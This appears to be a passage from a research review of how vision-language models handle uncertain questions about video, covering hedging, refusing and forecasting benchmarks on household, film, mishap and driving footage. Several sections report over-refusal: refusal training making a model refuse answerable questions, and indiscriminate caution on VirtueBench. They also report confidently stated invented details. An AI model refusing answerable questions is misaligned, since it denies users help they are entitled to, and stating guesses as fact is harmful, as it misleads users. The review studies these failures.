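L is the evidence level of the question and R is the type of the reply. H(L), the entropy of the levels, measures how uncertain the user is about the level before reading the reply. It is 1.561 bits for the 661 answerable, 429 guessable and 631 unanswerable questions. I(L;R), the mutual information, is how much the type of the reply reduces this uncertainty. The score is 100 if the type always identifies the level, and 0 if the model answers, guesses and refuses at the same rates on every level.

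A model that never guesses cannot score above 61.6. At best, it answers all 661 answerable questions and refuses the other 1,060. When it gives a definite answer, the user knows the question was answerable. When it refuses, the question could be one of the 429 guessable or 631 unanswerable ones, which leaves 0.974 bits of uncertainty. The average over all replies is 0.974 × 1,060/1,721 = 0.600 bits. The type of reply therefore removes 1.561 − 0.600 = 0.961 bits of the initial uncertainty, which gives a score of 100 × 0.961/1.561 = 61.6.

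The other ways of dividing three levels between two replies score lower. A model that refuses only the unanswerable questions scores 60.8, and one that treats the guessable questions differently from both other levels scores 51.9. Replying at random within a level can't raise the maximum score, because mutual information is a convex function of the reply probabilities and so a model that gives each level one fixed type of reply can always reach the maximum.

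The scores were far below this limit. No model scored above 18.2 under the plain prompt, and scores ranged from 10.8 to 44.9 when the prompt included the options. GPT-6.1 Terra scored highest under both prompts.

Readers need the separate rates to interpret evidence sensitivity. The score is almost the same for a model that refuses every guessable question (61.6) and one that answers them all as fact (60.8), although the first withholds useful guesses and the second misleads the user. The score also does not measure whether the content is right or whether the type of response suits the level of evidence, so a model that refused every answerable question and answered every unanswerable one could score just as well as one that did the reverse.

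### Training a model to hedge

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the models were unable to hedge or just hadn't been trained to. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B twice on the same 546 new questions about Charades clips, adjusting the language model but not the part that encodes images. The two runs used the same target replies for answerable and unanswerable questions but different ones for the 147 guessable questions. In refusal training, the target for these was "Cannot be determined from the video." In guess training, it was "Probably X, because C", where X was the annotators' guess and C the visible clue.

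With the three options offered, the results were:

| Outcome | Before | Refusal training | Guess training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessable, hedged correctly | 1.6% | 0.0% | 40.4% |
| Guessable, refused | 51.3% | 91.6% | 30.8% |
| Unanswerable, refused | 86.8% | 99.2% | 87.3% |
| Answerable, answered correctly | 89.3% | 79.9% | 84.4% |
| Answerable, refused | 2.7% | 15.7% | 2.1% |

Changing 147 training targets determined whether the model used the clues or discarded them. Refusal training also made the model refuse questions that the video answers. Guess training did less harm, making the model hedge on 7.3% of the answerable questions. It also raised correct hedges on Ego4D from 1.6% to 41.5%, although the training set contained no Ego4D clips. Without training, putting three worked examples in the prompt raised correct hedges only to 9.3% and reduced refusals of unanswerable questions.

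Guess training with the three-option prompt carried over only weakly to the plain prompt, where the model hedged correctly on 11.7% of the guessable questions. Training with both prompts raised this to 37.9%, so a request for a brief and direct answer need not prevent hedging. However, when offered the three options, the model trained with both prompts refused only 63.5% of questions about black clips, compared with 99.5% before training.

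Zhang and colleagues take the success of such light training as a sign that the model could already distinguish partial evidence from absent evidence and only lacked an incentive to express the difference. The model may also have learned from the wording of the questions. In one training clip of a woman on a sofa, the target answer to "What will the woman do next?" is a guess, while the target answer to a question about what she was doing earlier is a refusal. If many examples follow this pattern, the model could learn to say "probably" about the future without using any clues from the video.

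Wording cannot be the whole explanation, because the model with guess training on the three-option prompt still refused 95.0% of the questions about black clips. But those questions had been answerable before the clips were blacked out, so probably few of them were worded like forecasts. A text-only classifier, like the one He and Chen trained on another benchmark, would show how well the wording predicts the level.

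### What a person does next

Because ClueProbe's annotators wrote both the training and test questions, Zhang and colleagues also tested the models on 300 questions from STAR, an older set built on videos of people at home, with questions about what the person will do next. STAR includes the correct answers, so the researchers could measure how often the predictions were right. The models received the three-option prompt but no answer choices.

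| Qwen3-VL-8B | Guessed | Guessed correctly | Refused | Correct, hedged or not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.3% | 0.3% | 79.3% | 9.7% |
| Guess training | 73.7% | 24.3% | 24.0% | 25.7% |
| Guess training with both prompts | 91.0% | 31.1% | 6.0% | 33.4% |

After training, the model was more useful because it named the right action two to three times as often, but only about one guess in three was right. If "probably" means more likely than not, these hedged guesses were still overconfident. The grading may be somewhat harsh, because only one action counts as correct when the clip may suggest several. Even so, the training used "Probably" for every guess, however strong the clue, so it did not teach the model to use weaker words for weaker clues.

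Before training, the model gave a definite answer to about 58 of the 300 questions and got about half of those right. It may have answered mainly the easier questions, in which case its refusals were not arbitrary.

### Video tests without a middle response

In other video tests, a model can only answer or refuse. Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Can Video LLMs Refuse to Answer?*, built UVQA by altering the description of a video and having GPT-4 write a question about the altered version. A question may ask for the breed of a cat when the video shows no cat. Before special training, three models recognised practically none of these questions as unanswerable. A model can often detect the false assumption if someone first asks it whether the video shows a cat. No similar check works for a question about the next action, because a clip that ends before the action never shows it, even when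 the clues are strong.

UVQA shows that over-refusal depends on how a model learns to refuse. After supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates sample replies, Video-LLaVA refused half of the answerable questions that it had previously got right. After training on pairs of better and worse replies, it refused 14% of those questions. Zhang and colleagues also used imitation, which may have caused part of the damage in their refusal training. The sample replies must have contributed too, because the ones for guessable questions were refusals.

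*VirtueBench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers missing footage rather than false premises. Models answered questions about long videos from between 64 and 1,024 frames, so the decisive moment was sometimes missing. Each of the 1,328 items has a separate correct answer for each number of frames. With 64 frames and an instruction not to guess, GPT-4o refused 71.0% of the questions that could not be answered from the frames, GPT-5 refused 33.5% and Keye-VL-8B refused 0.2%. Qwen2.5-VL-72B refused 80.2% but got only 30.1% of the answerable questions right, so its caution was partly indiscriminate. Removing the instruction cut the refusal rate by nearly half for most models that could refuse.

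In one of Yu and colleagues' cases, the 64 frames show only fragments of the Gucci family tree, and the question is how many grandsons the founder had. GPT-5-chat gave the right number, which they attribute to general knowledge. The missing frames fall within the video's running time, so the test is more about gaps in the record than about prediction.

Tests on streams come closer to prediction. A stream reaches the model frame by frame, and the user may ask about something that hasn't happened yet. According to Zhang and colleagues, STORM-Bench includes questions posed before the evidence appears, but still treats every question as either answerable or not. *StreamClarify* (2026) includes questions for which the video so far supports none of the offered answers, and the model should choose to abstain. Questions that require a model to respond on its own initiative are still uncommon in some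 widely used tests. *Don't Pause! Every prediction matters in a streaming video* (2026) puts their share at 10.5% in OVO-Bench, compared with 100% in its own set.

A model watching a stream can wait before answering, so these tests have to grade when it answers as well as what it answers. In one *InteractionBench* (2026) case, the user asks at the very start whether Task Manager or Device Manager was opened first. A model that guessed before seeing the evidence would be right half the time. *StreamReady* (Azad, Vineet and Rawat, 2026) therefore lowers the score if the answer comes too early or too late. *MemAct* (2026) asks 2,000 questions before their evidence appears and lets the model say "wait" or "answer" at each step. Its timing score counts the first answer only if it comes within five seconds after the question becomes answerable.

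It is hard to tell when the clues are sufficient for an answer. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) warns that the time when a video shows an answer may differ from the time when a viewer could first work it out. For example, if the mouse pointer is resting on the Task Manager icon, a viewer has good reason to guess "probably Task Manager" a second before the window opens. A model that can only wait or answer cannot give this tentative guess.

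## Later frames of films and of clips with surprising endings

Unlike a household clip, a film is scripted, and the model's training text may include its plot. A VLM can correctly describe a later scene in three ways. It can extend visible motion, as when a vase is already tipping off a shelf. It can follow genre convention, since a couple that quarrels at the start of a romantic comedy usually ends up together. Or it can recall the plot, using the frame only to identify the film.

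### Films the model already knows

A model's correct answer about what follows a film frame may come from memory of the film. Near the end of Disney's *Frozen* (2013), Anna is dying from a spell that only an act of true love can break, and her fiancé Hans leans in to kiss her. His movement and the conventions of the genre both suggest a kiss, but he stops and reveals that he doesn't love her. A model that sees a frame from that moment and answers "He will pull away" is right, but almost certainly from memory, because nothing in the frame hints at it. In most scenes the plot follows what the picture and the genre suggest, so a correct answer could come from either of them or from memory.

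*DIS-CO* (Duarte, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether VLMs recognise films from single frames. Its method got the title right for nearly 90% of frames from *Frozen*, but for less than 2% of those from *Aquaman and the Lost Kingdom*, which came out after the models' training data ended. For older films, GPT-4o also named the title for 34% of the hard frames, which show landscapes, objects or minor characters.

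Language models can often answer questions about a mainstream film's story from its title alone. In *Long Story Short*, Ghermi, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave models only a film's title and a question. The best score was 79.2% on mainstream films and 24.0% on amateur short films. Neither study tested whether a model has memorized what follows a particular frame, but together they make this likely for famous scenes.

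Testing a model on an unreleased clip would rule out recall. If the shot of Hans came from an unknown film, the model would be justified in saying "He will probably kiss her" but not "He will kiss her". Using a film released after the training cutoff might not rule out recall, because Duarte and colleagues found that models sometimes identified films that studios had announced but not yet released. Amateur films are a cheaper substitute, but the ones Ghermi and colleagues used are on YouTube and Vimeo, so newer models may have trained on them.

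### Two possible next events

In *What is More Likely to Happen Next?*, Lei, Yu and colleagues (2020) built an early test called VLEP. According to *EventFormer* (2025), VLEP was the first to pose event prediction as multiple choice. It has 28,726 questions about clips from six television series and from YouTube vlogs. The clips average about six seconds and come with their dialogue. For each question, the model chooses between two possible next events. In one example, a detective will either read the text message on a phone or hand the phone to a suspect.

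For half of the questions, paid writers composed both events, one with more than a 50% chance of happening and one with less. Three other people then ranked the two by likelihood, and the question was kept only if at least three of the four people, counting the writer, agreed. For the other half, Lei and colleagues took the wrong option from a different clip. The answer key therefore records what people thought likely, not what the episode showed. A model that had memorized the episode could lose a point if the less likely event happened.

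People chose the expected event 90.50% of the time, and the best model did so 67.46% of the time. But a text model that never saw the clips reached 75.34% on the first round of questions, because the writers' unlikely events often contained a negation ("says nothing at all") or a rude act such as a punch. In a second round, Lei and colleagues asked writers to revise any unlikely event that a model could spot too easily. Two years later, *Language Models with Image Descriptors are Strong Few-Shot Video-Language Learners* (2022) reported that a language model given text descriptions of the frames and ten worked examples beat the best trained video model by about four points.

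VLEP defines its correct answers by probability, which suits questions about the future, but it doesn't require the model to give a probability. A model that assigns an event a 51% chance picks the same option and gets the same score as one that assigns it 99%.

### Clips that end in a mishap

*Black Swan* (2024) uses only clips with a surprising event. Its 1,655 "fail" videos from YouTube show accidents, pranks and other mishaps, and half of them last less than nine seconds. The researchers cut each video into a beginning that stops shortly before the surprise, a middle that contains it and an end that shows the result. In the forecasting task, the model sees only the beginning and describes what could happen next. In the hidden-middle task, it sees the beginning and the end and works out what happened in between. In the full-video task, it sees all three parts.

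One annotator per clip went through the same stages. They watched the beginning and wrote three possible continuations, then watched the end, rejected those that no longer fitted and wrote new ones. The rejected continuations became wrong options in the hidden-middle task. The correct option is an explanation that fits both the beginning and the end, whether or not it is what happened.

| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | People |
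|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden middle, three options | 65.1% | 58.7% | 90.0% |
| Hidden middle, yes or no | 62.4% | 63.2% | 85.3% |
| Full video, three options | 79.3% | 71.0% | 95.3% |
| Full video, yes or no | 60.1% | 52.9% | 92.0% |

Each human score is the better of two students' results on 100 or 150 questions, so it represents a careful viewer rather than an average one. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may do much better.

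The gap is largest in the last row, where the models saw the whole event and only had to confirm or reject a description of it. Much of the difficulty was therefore in seeing what happened rather than predicting it. An experiment with LLaVA-Video, an open model, also suggests this. Its score on 150 hidden-middle questions rose from 58.6% to 65.0% when the researchers added human descriptions of the beginning and the end, and to 68.6% when they also explained how the two differed.

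In the forecasting task, models did about as well as people. Raters who saw only the beginning of each video scored GPT-4o's forecasts 3.72 out of 5 for correctness and human forecasts 3.38, although the human forecasts covered just 20 videos. The raters judged whether a forecast was plausible, which is fair for an open question, but not whether it was too certain. The prompt asked what "could" happen, so an unhedged forecast was less misleading than it would be in reply to "What will happen?"

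### When the ending defies expectation

In one hidden-middle question, a garbage truck lifts a tree at the beginning and holds it higher at the end. The correct option was that the truck would malfunction and drop the tree. GPT-4o, reasoning step by step, mentioned the tree but also noticed some green bins, and it concluded that the truck had stopped to collect rubbish. The researchers attribute such errors to assumptions about how things usually behave.

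People also guess wrong about surprising events. In 319 of the 1,655 clips, every explanation the annotator gave after seeing the beginning and the end proved wrong once the middle was shown. GPT-4o scored 57.0% on the hidden-middle questions about these clips and 67.1% on the rest. The researchers suggest that models may struggle with highly unpredictable events. However, the option counted as correct for these clips is an explanation that the full video disproved, so a lower score does not mean that the models were worse at working out what really happened.

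Clips with surprising endings are also unsuitable for measuring overconfidence without some correction. Nearly every garbage truck that stops beside a bin empties it. A model that gives this outcome 98% may be well calibrated on ordinary street footage but will look very overconfident on clips selected because something went wrong. The annotators knew that the middle contained "the interesting event", but the models' prompts did not mention this. A fair test would either state in the prompt how the clips were selected or mix surprising clips with ordinary ones in realistic proportions.

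### Is expressed doubt an evasion?

In one forecast in *Black Swan*, the open model VideoChat2 described someone being given the steering wheel, "leading to an unpredictable outcome". The clip did not show anyone being given the wheel. The researchers comment that expressing uncertainty is not wrong, and is better than hallucinating or giving an entirely wrong answer, but that "it is often a way for the model to avoid the question".

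The criticism fits this reply. "An unpredictable outcome" names no event and would be true of every clip in the collection. The model also expressed doubt in the wrong place. It hedged about the ending, where so vague an answer could not be wrong, but stated the invented handover as fact.

Models can avoid evasive answers without hedging less. "The driver will probably lose control and hit the kerb" expresses doubt but still commits to an outcome that the rest of the clip can prove wrong. Even people who had seen both the beginning and the end of the 319 clips often explained the middle wrongly, which is a good reason for models to answer this way. A grader could separate evasion from hedging by checking first whether the reply names an outcome that would exclude others, and then how certain it sounds. The ratings in *Black Swan* covered correctness, thoughtfulness, detail and contradictions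 with the video, but not certainty.

### One to three steps ahead

*Fostering Video Reasoning via Next-Event Prediction* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces FutureBench, an event-prediction test with 1,056 multiple-choice questions. Each question gives the model the first part of a video and a description of how the video ends. In three groups of questions, the model picks the one, two or three missing events. A fourth group also reveals some of the later events and asks for the ones between them. Because the model is told the ending, the task is closer to inferring the hidden middle than to forecasting. Someone who asks a chatbot what happens next can't tell it the ending.

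*Imagine Before You Predict* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest score among these studies, 85.4%, for its model FUTURE-L1. *VepAgent* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports 81.4% for a model half the size that can use tools to re-examine the video, for example by enlarging part of a frame. *Video-CoE* (Su, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to list the events so far before predicting the next one.

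| Model | One step | Two steps | Three steps | Events in between | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 59.6% | 57.3% | 62.6% | 55.6% | 57.9% |
| GPT-4o | 61.9% | 61.7% | 72.1% | 51.6% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 64.2% | 65.8% | 66.2% | 55.8% | 61.0% |
| Video-CoE | 80.9% | 83.9% | 71.6% | 71.4% | 75.0% |
| VepAgent | 82.1% | 88.6% | 80.1% | 78.9% | 81.4% |
| FUTURE-L1 | 83.2% | 86.5% | 86.6% | 85.1% | 85.4% |

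The last three models were trained specifically to predict events. FUTURE-L1 started from Qwen3-VL-8B, so training added 24 points. Jiang and colleagues tested no proprietary model newer than GPT-5.

GPT-4o did ten points better at three steps than at one, even though a longer horizon should make a forecast harder. This is possibly because a wrong sequence of three events offers more chances to detect a conflict with the given ending.

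A correct choice also does not prove that the model predicted anything from the video. Su and colleagues found that models tend to summarise the video roughly, go through the options and pick the most relevant one, and that they attend much less to the images than to the text. Chen and colleagues describe a similar shortcut, in which models choose the option whose wording is closest to the question. However, OpenAI's o4-mini scored only 32.0% on FutureBench when it was given the text without the video.

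Film seems to benefit less from such training than other footage. On a second benchmark, NEPBench, Chen and colleagues raised their base model's score from 27.4% to 83.5% on household scenes and from 42.1% to 83.6% on cooking videos, but only from 49.0% to 54.8% on clips from VidSitu, a collection of film scenes. One possible reason is that stories often lack the standard order of recipes, but the training set may also have contained fewer film scenes.

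### Training on the future that happened

Wang and colleagues also proposed next-event training, in which a model sees the first part of a video and learns to describe the rest. After training on 3,000 examples, Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved from 52.6% to 61.3% on FutureBench. The method needs no human labels, because another model describes the later footage. Wang and colleagues draw a basketball play as a tree of possible continuations and mark the branch that occurred, which becomes the only correct answer. They argue that a model can still learn general patterns of cause and effect when the exact future turns out differently.

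This argument is sound for the model's internal confidence. If an unguarded player scores 80% of the time, a model trained on thousands of such plays can learn to give "scores" a probability near 80%. But each training description states the outcome flatly, so the model also learns to write "The player scores" without a hedge, which can leave the user with no sign of that probability.

Rewarding only correct choices doesn't teach a model to express doubt either, because the reward is the same whether the model was almost sure or barely preferred the option. Chen and colleagues add a bonus that can even favour the less likely option. To discourage the wording shortcut, they give a correct answer with perfect reasoning a reward of 0.85 if its wording is the closest to the question and 1.00 if it is the furthest. If wrong answers get no reward, the closest option has an expected reward of 0.425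 when it has a 50% chance of being right, while the furthest has an expected reward of 0.45 with only a 45% chance. Adding the bonus to a reward for correctness alone raised accuracy from 74.6% to 76.3%, but it also gives the model a reason to choose an option that it considers less likely.

### The exact future frame

Predictions in words can be right because they are vague: "They will collide" does not specify where the objects come to rest. In *DynaPix*, Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2026) therefore ask models to pick the true future frame from four images. The clips show simulated collisions, and most of the wrong images come from the same scene at the wrong moment.

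On questions about the frame right after the next collision, the best answering model, Qwen3-VL-8B with reasoning, was right 65.1% of the time. On questions about the scene one or two seconds later, the best score was 27.3%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. People scored 83.3% on those later-scene questions, so the images contain enough information to answer them. The human study covered only 59 questions across all types, and all the models were open.

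The 65.1% may overstate the ability to predict. VLM2Vec, which only measures how well images and text match, scored 71.1% on the collision questions, while people scored 58.3%. A model can apparently do well on these questions by comparing appearances, without forecasting anything.

The simulator produces only one future, so treating one as correct makes more sense here than in a film. But every model had to choose an image, even when it could not tell which was right. On the timing questions, a model that assigned each image a probability of 25% and one that assigned its choice 95% could both score 27%.

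### What a test of overconfidence would need

All these tests except VLEP rely at some point on a single recorded future. In film, that future can be almost arbitrary. The thriller *Fatal Attraction* (1987) originally ended with the stalker killing herself. Test audiences disliked this, so the studio had the ending reshot, and in the released version her lover's wife kills her. A test built from the released version would mark the original ending as wrong, even though the director had filmed it.

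The first addition would be a probability for every option, including "something else". In the staircase film, the options might be that the woman leaves, the man persuades her to stay, or something else happens. If one model gives these 60%, 30% and 10%, and another gives 97%, 2% and 1%, both choose "she leaves" and get the same multiple-choice score. The Brier score, taken as the sum of squared errors over the three options, can separate them. If she stays, the cautious model scores 0.86 and the confident one 1.90, where lower is better. If she leaves, they score 0.26 and 0.001.

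One film cannot show which model had the right amount of confidence, and nobody can rerun the scene. Forecasts from a panel of people who have not seen the film can partly make up for this. If the 60%, 30% and 10% were the true chances, the cautious model would average 0.54 and the confident one 0.76. But the panel's average forecast only estimates those chances, and a director who plays on viewers' expectations may mislead the whole panel. The panel's forecasts would therefore also need to be checked against the recorded endings of many clips, to show whether a model is more overconfident than people or whether the films are hard to predict.

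The panel could also supply several plausible endings. *Black Swan* has three continuations for each clip, but they come from one person and have no probabilities. If many people wrote continuations and others rated how likely each was, a grader could give credit for a well-supported forecast that didn't come true. The test should also include a plain "What happens next?", because a model may give sensible percentages when asked for them and still answer an ordinary question without hedging.

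As with the backgammon positions, about 100 unreleased clips would be enough to detect overconfidence in a model that answers with 95% confidence but is right 60% of the time.

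## Driving scenes and what happens seconds later

Dashcam footage is unscripted, and the rest of the recording shows where every vehicle was one, four or twelve seconds later. Researchers can use it to measure how forecasts get worse further into the future. *Probing the Reliability of Driving VLMs* (Chang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a benchmark called FutureVQA.

Five annotators wrote roughly 2,700 questions and answers about frames from driving videos, such as what the speed limit is or what colour the car on the far right is. GPT-4o added wrong options to make four choices, and the annotators checked that only one was right. The model received five seconds of video, at one frame per second, ending 1 to 12 seconds before the frame the question was about. Its instructions were to imagine that it was looking at the later frame and to reply with one option and no explanation.

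Models tested on FutureVQA could not hedge or abstain, and they were not asked how sure they were. FutureVQA measures only how often their forecasts are right. By ClueProbe's standard, its questions differ in how much evidence the clip provides. The speed limit will probably be the same in four seconds, so a sign in the clip supports a good guess. But the clip can't show the colour of the car that will be on the far right in twelve seconds if that car hasn't come into view yet.

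### Accuracy from 1 to 12 seconds ahead

Each model answered every question four times with the options in a different order, and an answer counted only if all four rounds were right. The results for seven models were:

| Model | With the real frame | 1 second ahead | 4 seconds ahead | 12 seconds ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.1% | 61.9% | 49.5% | 40.7% |
| GPT-4o | 66.1% | 59.1% | 41.1% | 31.6% |
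| LLaVA-Video | 58.1% | 53.7% | 46.5% | 43.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 54.5% | 47.7% | 36.0% | 32.0% |
| Video-LLaMA2 | 54.3% | 52.4% | 41.2% | 37.2% |
| Yi-VL-34B | 41.2% | 38.1% | 30.0% | 26.1% |
| CogVLM-17B | 29.3% | 22.8% | 19.4% | 14.0% |

GPT-4o scored 8 points higher than LLaVA-Video at reading the real frames, but LLaVA-Video scored almost 12 points higher at predicting the scene at 12 seconds. LLaVA-Video kept 75% of its accuracy on the real frames, while GPT-4o kept 48%. Chang and colleagues conclude that a model can read a scene well and still predict badly. The models that were worst at reading the frames also predicted poorly.

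LLaVA-Video may lead because it was trained on videos as well as images. The models all date from early 2025 or before, so the ranking is weak evidence of how current models compare.

Some of the loss occurs because the clip contains less evidence about later frames. Chang and colleagues report no human scores, so we don't know how much accuracy a careful driver would lose between 1 and 12 seconds. Most models stayed accurate on questions about objects that do not appear in the scene, while GPT-4o's accuracy fell most on questions about where things are. This makes sense, because positions in traffic change every second but most absent objects don't appear later.

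### What shuffled options reveal

Shuffling the options changed whether the models answered correctly, even when they could see the real frame. GPT-4o answered 76.2% of questions correctly in a single round but only 66.1% correctly in all four rounds. The same measure fell from 65.4% to 58.1% for LLaVA-Video and from 53.1% to 29.3% for CogVLM.

A simple calculation shows how much of this could come from guessing. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and picks at random among the four options on the rest. It then scores:

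one round = k + (1 − k) / 4

all four rounds = k + (1 − k) / 256

GPT-4o scored 76.2% in one round, which gives k = 68.3% and a predicted score of 68.4% over four rounds. It actually scored 66.1%, so random guessing could explain most of its drop. CogVLM was predicted to score 37.7% but scored 29.3%. It may have had only a weak preference for many of its right answers, or the order of the options may have influenced it. LLaVA-Video was predicted to score 54.0% but scored 58.1%, possibly because it made the same lucky guess in every round. Chang and colleagues give conflicting explanations for the drop. In one passage they attribute it mainly to guessing, and in another to shifts caused by the new order of the options.

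A model whose answer changes with the order of the options is uncertain, but a user who asks only once sees a single letter and can't tell whether the model would choose the same answer again. Asking several times can reveal this uncertainty. Farquhar and colleagues' semantic entropy is based on the same idea.

Instability in a model's answers does not show how much confidence it would report if asked. A stable answer may also be poorly supported, since a model may predict every time that the woman on the staircase will leave.

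The four-round rule may even favour models that repeat the same answer when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose the clues make it 60% likely that the next car will be silver and 40% likely that it will be black. A model that always answers "silver" is right in all four rounds 60% of the time. A model that picks silver in 60% of rounds and black in 40% is right in 52% of single rounds, but in all four only 9% of the time. Always choosing the likelier colour is the better policy, but the rule widens its advantage from 8 points to 51. If GPT-4o's choices vary more when it has less evidence, this could explain part of its steep fall at long horizons.

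### Comparing a forecast with a description of the real frame

Chang and colleagues also had models describe the future scene in their own words. The model first described the later frame from the past video alone, then described the real frame after seeing it. The researchers measured how much the wording of the two descriptions overlapped. An advantage of using the model's own description as the reference is that its habits of wording and vision affect both texts. For example, a model that calls every van a bus will do so both times, so the mistake won't lower its score.

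But a forecast can match the model's own mistakes, so Chang and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate the forecasts from 1 to 10 on whether the objects were present and in the right place. A 34-billion-parameter model they built scored 5.36 at 1 second, 3.03 at 4 seconds and 2.98 at 12 seconds.

Their formal criterion for a reliable model is:

P(description | past frames) ≈ P(description | future frame)

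This cannot hold in every case unless the past determines the future. Suppose the car in front turns left in 60% of situations like this one. The real frame will show whether it turned, so a description of that frame should put the probability of a left turn near 0% or 100%. A good forecast puts it at 60%. The forecast and the description should agree only on average, over all the futures that could follow the same clip. A model that meets the criterion more closely in a single case may therefore just be overconfident and lucky.

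The training method has the same weakness. The original model writes descriptions of real future frames, and a copy of it learns to produce those descriptions from the preceding five seconds, so no human labels are needed. The training data contained about 84,000 frames from 16 cities. Errors count less the further ahead the model predicts, with a weight of 1/2 at 1 second, 1/16 at 4 seconds and 1/4,096 at 12 seconds. When answering, the trained model describes the scene in at most four steps, from the near future to the more distant one.

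For the 34-billion-parameter model, accuracy 12 seconds ahead rose from 38.1% to 43.6%, although training gave very little weight to errors that far ahead. Accuracy 1 second ahead rose only from 60.2% to 60.8%. Without the step-by-step descriptions, the trained model scored 41.3% at 12 seconds, so both parts of the method helped. GPT-4o's rating of the 12-second forecasts rose from 2.98 to 4.66.

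The main drawback was that each extra description delayed the answer. Accuracy on real frames fell slightly in a single round, from 73.5% to 72.3%, but not over four rounds. Chang and colleagues also warn that the model can inherit errors from the descriptions it learns from. They don't discuss the effect on wording, which may matter more to a user. Like next-event training, the method teaches a model to describe the future without hedging.

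### Driving decisions without a picture

A model may give a definite answer about the road without using the picture. Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026), in *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, tested this with six open models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. They wrote yes-or-no questions for 520 images from the driver's point of view, such as whether to turn on the headlights. Including rewordings, there were 26,788 question-answer pairs. The models answered with the photograph and again with a blank image.

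On the weather questions asked with the photograph, accuracy ranged from 60.1% for Moondream 2B to 78.3% for LLaVA-OneVision 8B. Some models strongly favored one answer. Moondream favored yes, and was right on 76.0% of the questions whose answer was yes and 46.5% of those whose answer was no. SmolVLM 2.2B favored no, and was right on 43.8% and 85.8% respectively. Moondream scored 80.2% on night scenes but only 36.6% on clear days. At night, "yes" is usually the right answer to a question about headlights or slowing down, so a model that favors yes scores well even if it makes little use of the photograph.

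Gangisetty and colleagues also added artificial fog, rain or snow to photographs taken in clear weather. The models changed their answers in 13.4% to 39.3% of cases, and in 29.2% on average. The researchers consider this too low, but it isn't obvious how often the answers should change. Fog should change the answer about headlights, but not the answer about whether a visible traffic light is red. The measure also counts a change from a right answer to a wrong one as sensitivity to the weather.

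The models failed more clearly when questions were reworded. On the weather questions, their answers stayed the same under a harmless rewording 78.5% to 87.1% of the time. When the new question contained a negation, five of the six models were right only 36.6% to 52.2% of the time, while Qwen2.5-VL 7B reached 73.4%. A model that says yes to both "Is it safe to enter?" and "Is it unsafe to enter?" contradicts itself. If it gave a percentage for each statement, the two should add up to 100%, so they could not both be high.

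Some of the questions asked what other road users would do. On these, the scores ranged from 16.6% to 87.5%, but the best of them are less impressive than they look:

| Model | Right when the answer is yes | Right when the answer is no | Right on prediction questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moondream 2B | 92.3% | 14.2% | 16.6% |
| InternVL3 8B | 67.1% | 73.2% | 76.3% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 51.9% | 75.1% | 75.5% |
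| LLaVA-OneVision 8B | 62.4% | 74.9% | 76.3% |
| SmolVLM 2.2B | 41.3% | 83.5% | 85.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 51.3% | 88.0% | 87.5% |

The two middle columns cover the whole group of questions about positions, predictions and plans. Each model's score on the predictions is within about three points of its score on questions whose answer is no, probably because nearly all the prediction questions have that answer. If so, a program that always said no would beat every model in the table on predictions. Over the whole group, about a quarter of the answers seem to be yes, so the same program would score about 75%. Only Qwen2.5-VL did better, with 78.8%.

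The answer key also has a weakness. Gangisetty and colleagues derived it by applying fixed rules to the labelled positions of objects in the image, so it contains predictions rather than a record of what the drivers and pedestrians did next.

In a separate step, Gangisetty and colleagues asked four of the models for a decision and a short explanation on examples that had gone wrong. They report that without an image the models often confidently recommended a driving action instead of saying they lacked visual information, though some replies were refusals. Many wrong explanations cited general safety rules or hazards that weren't there, such as a wet road. The researchers judged confidence by reading the replies, not from a percentage or an internal measure. Because they chose failures, the examples show that such replies occur but not how often.

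The main yes-or-no test doesn't measure that rate either, because its prompt required one of those two words and so gave models no accepted way to report a blank image. Zhang and colleagues did allow refusals for household clips, and the models refused at widely different rates when the screen was black.

### Drivers and models watching the same clips

In *Robusto-2*, Cespedes, Chincha and colleagues (2026) showed 20 five-second dashcam clips to ten licensed drivers from Lima, ten from New York and ten VLMs, and asked them all the same 20 questions about each clip. For most questions, they told the models to rely only on the frames, to avoid guessing, and to say if the frames were not enough to determine the answer.

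This instruction did not prevent unfounded answers. A Gemini model stated which vehicles had the right of way in one New York clip, reasoning that the traffic light facing the camera was red. Cespedes and colleagues say that it hallucinated the light. Their scoring does not show how often the models refused to answer. A language model compared the answers in pairs and set aside the pairs it could not meaningfully compare, which made up 15% to 21% of the total, depending on the kind of question. These include both pairs in which one answer was "I don't know" and pairs in which the two answers were about different things.

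For the remaining pairs, the scoring measured agreement instead of correctness, as Cespedes and colleagues stress. Agreement between people and models averaged 0.218 on a scale from −2 to 2. The average fell to about zero without the models related to the judge, which had given those models higher scores. The clips also exaggerate disagreement, because Cespedes and colleagues picked from 200 candidates the ones on which the models differed most.

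One question is directly about an unseen event, and its answer is the probability, to two decimal places, that a crash will occur in the moments after the last frame. In one example, Meta's Perception-LM gave a different probability from the people and also a different colour for the traffic light, so the difference about the crash could come from a misreading of the scene.

The risk of a crash in most driving is too small to express in two decimal places. If every five-second stretch carried a 1% risk, a driver would crash about once every eight minutes. The right estimate for an ordinary clip therefore rounds to 0.00, and even 0.05, which sounds cautious, is far too high. These clips show jaywalkers, street vendors and sudden braking, so the risk is higher than usual, but nobody knows by how much. The outcomes of 20 clips would be too few to tell, because even if the true risk were 5% per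 clip, there would be a 36% chance of no crash.

The models' numerical ratings were also unstable. Each model rated every clip 20 times on scales from 1 to 10, including one for how hazardous the situation was. A model's repeated ratings of the same clip had an average standard deviation of 1.13 points, compared with 0.85 between clips. A single hazard rating may therefore depend more on chance than on the clip.

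### Confidence when the view gets worse

In *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026) measured confidence more directly. They gave five models questions from four driving datasets, first with clean images and then with artificial glare, fog, motion blur or blurred patches on the lens. They reported accuracy, ECE, the Brier score and AUROC.

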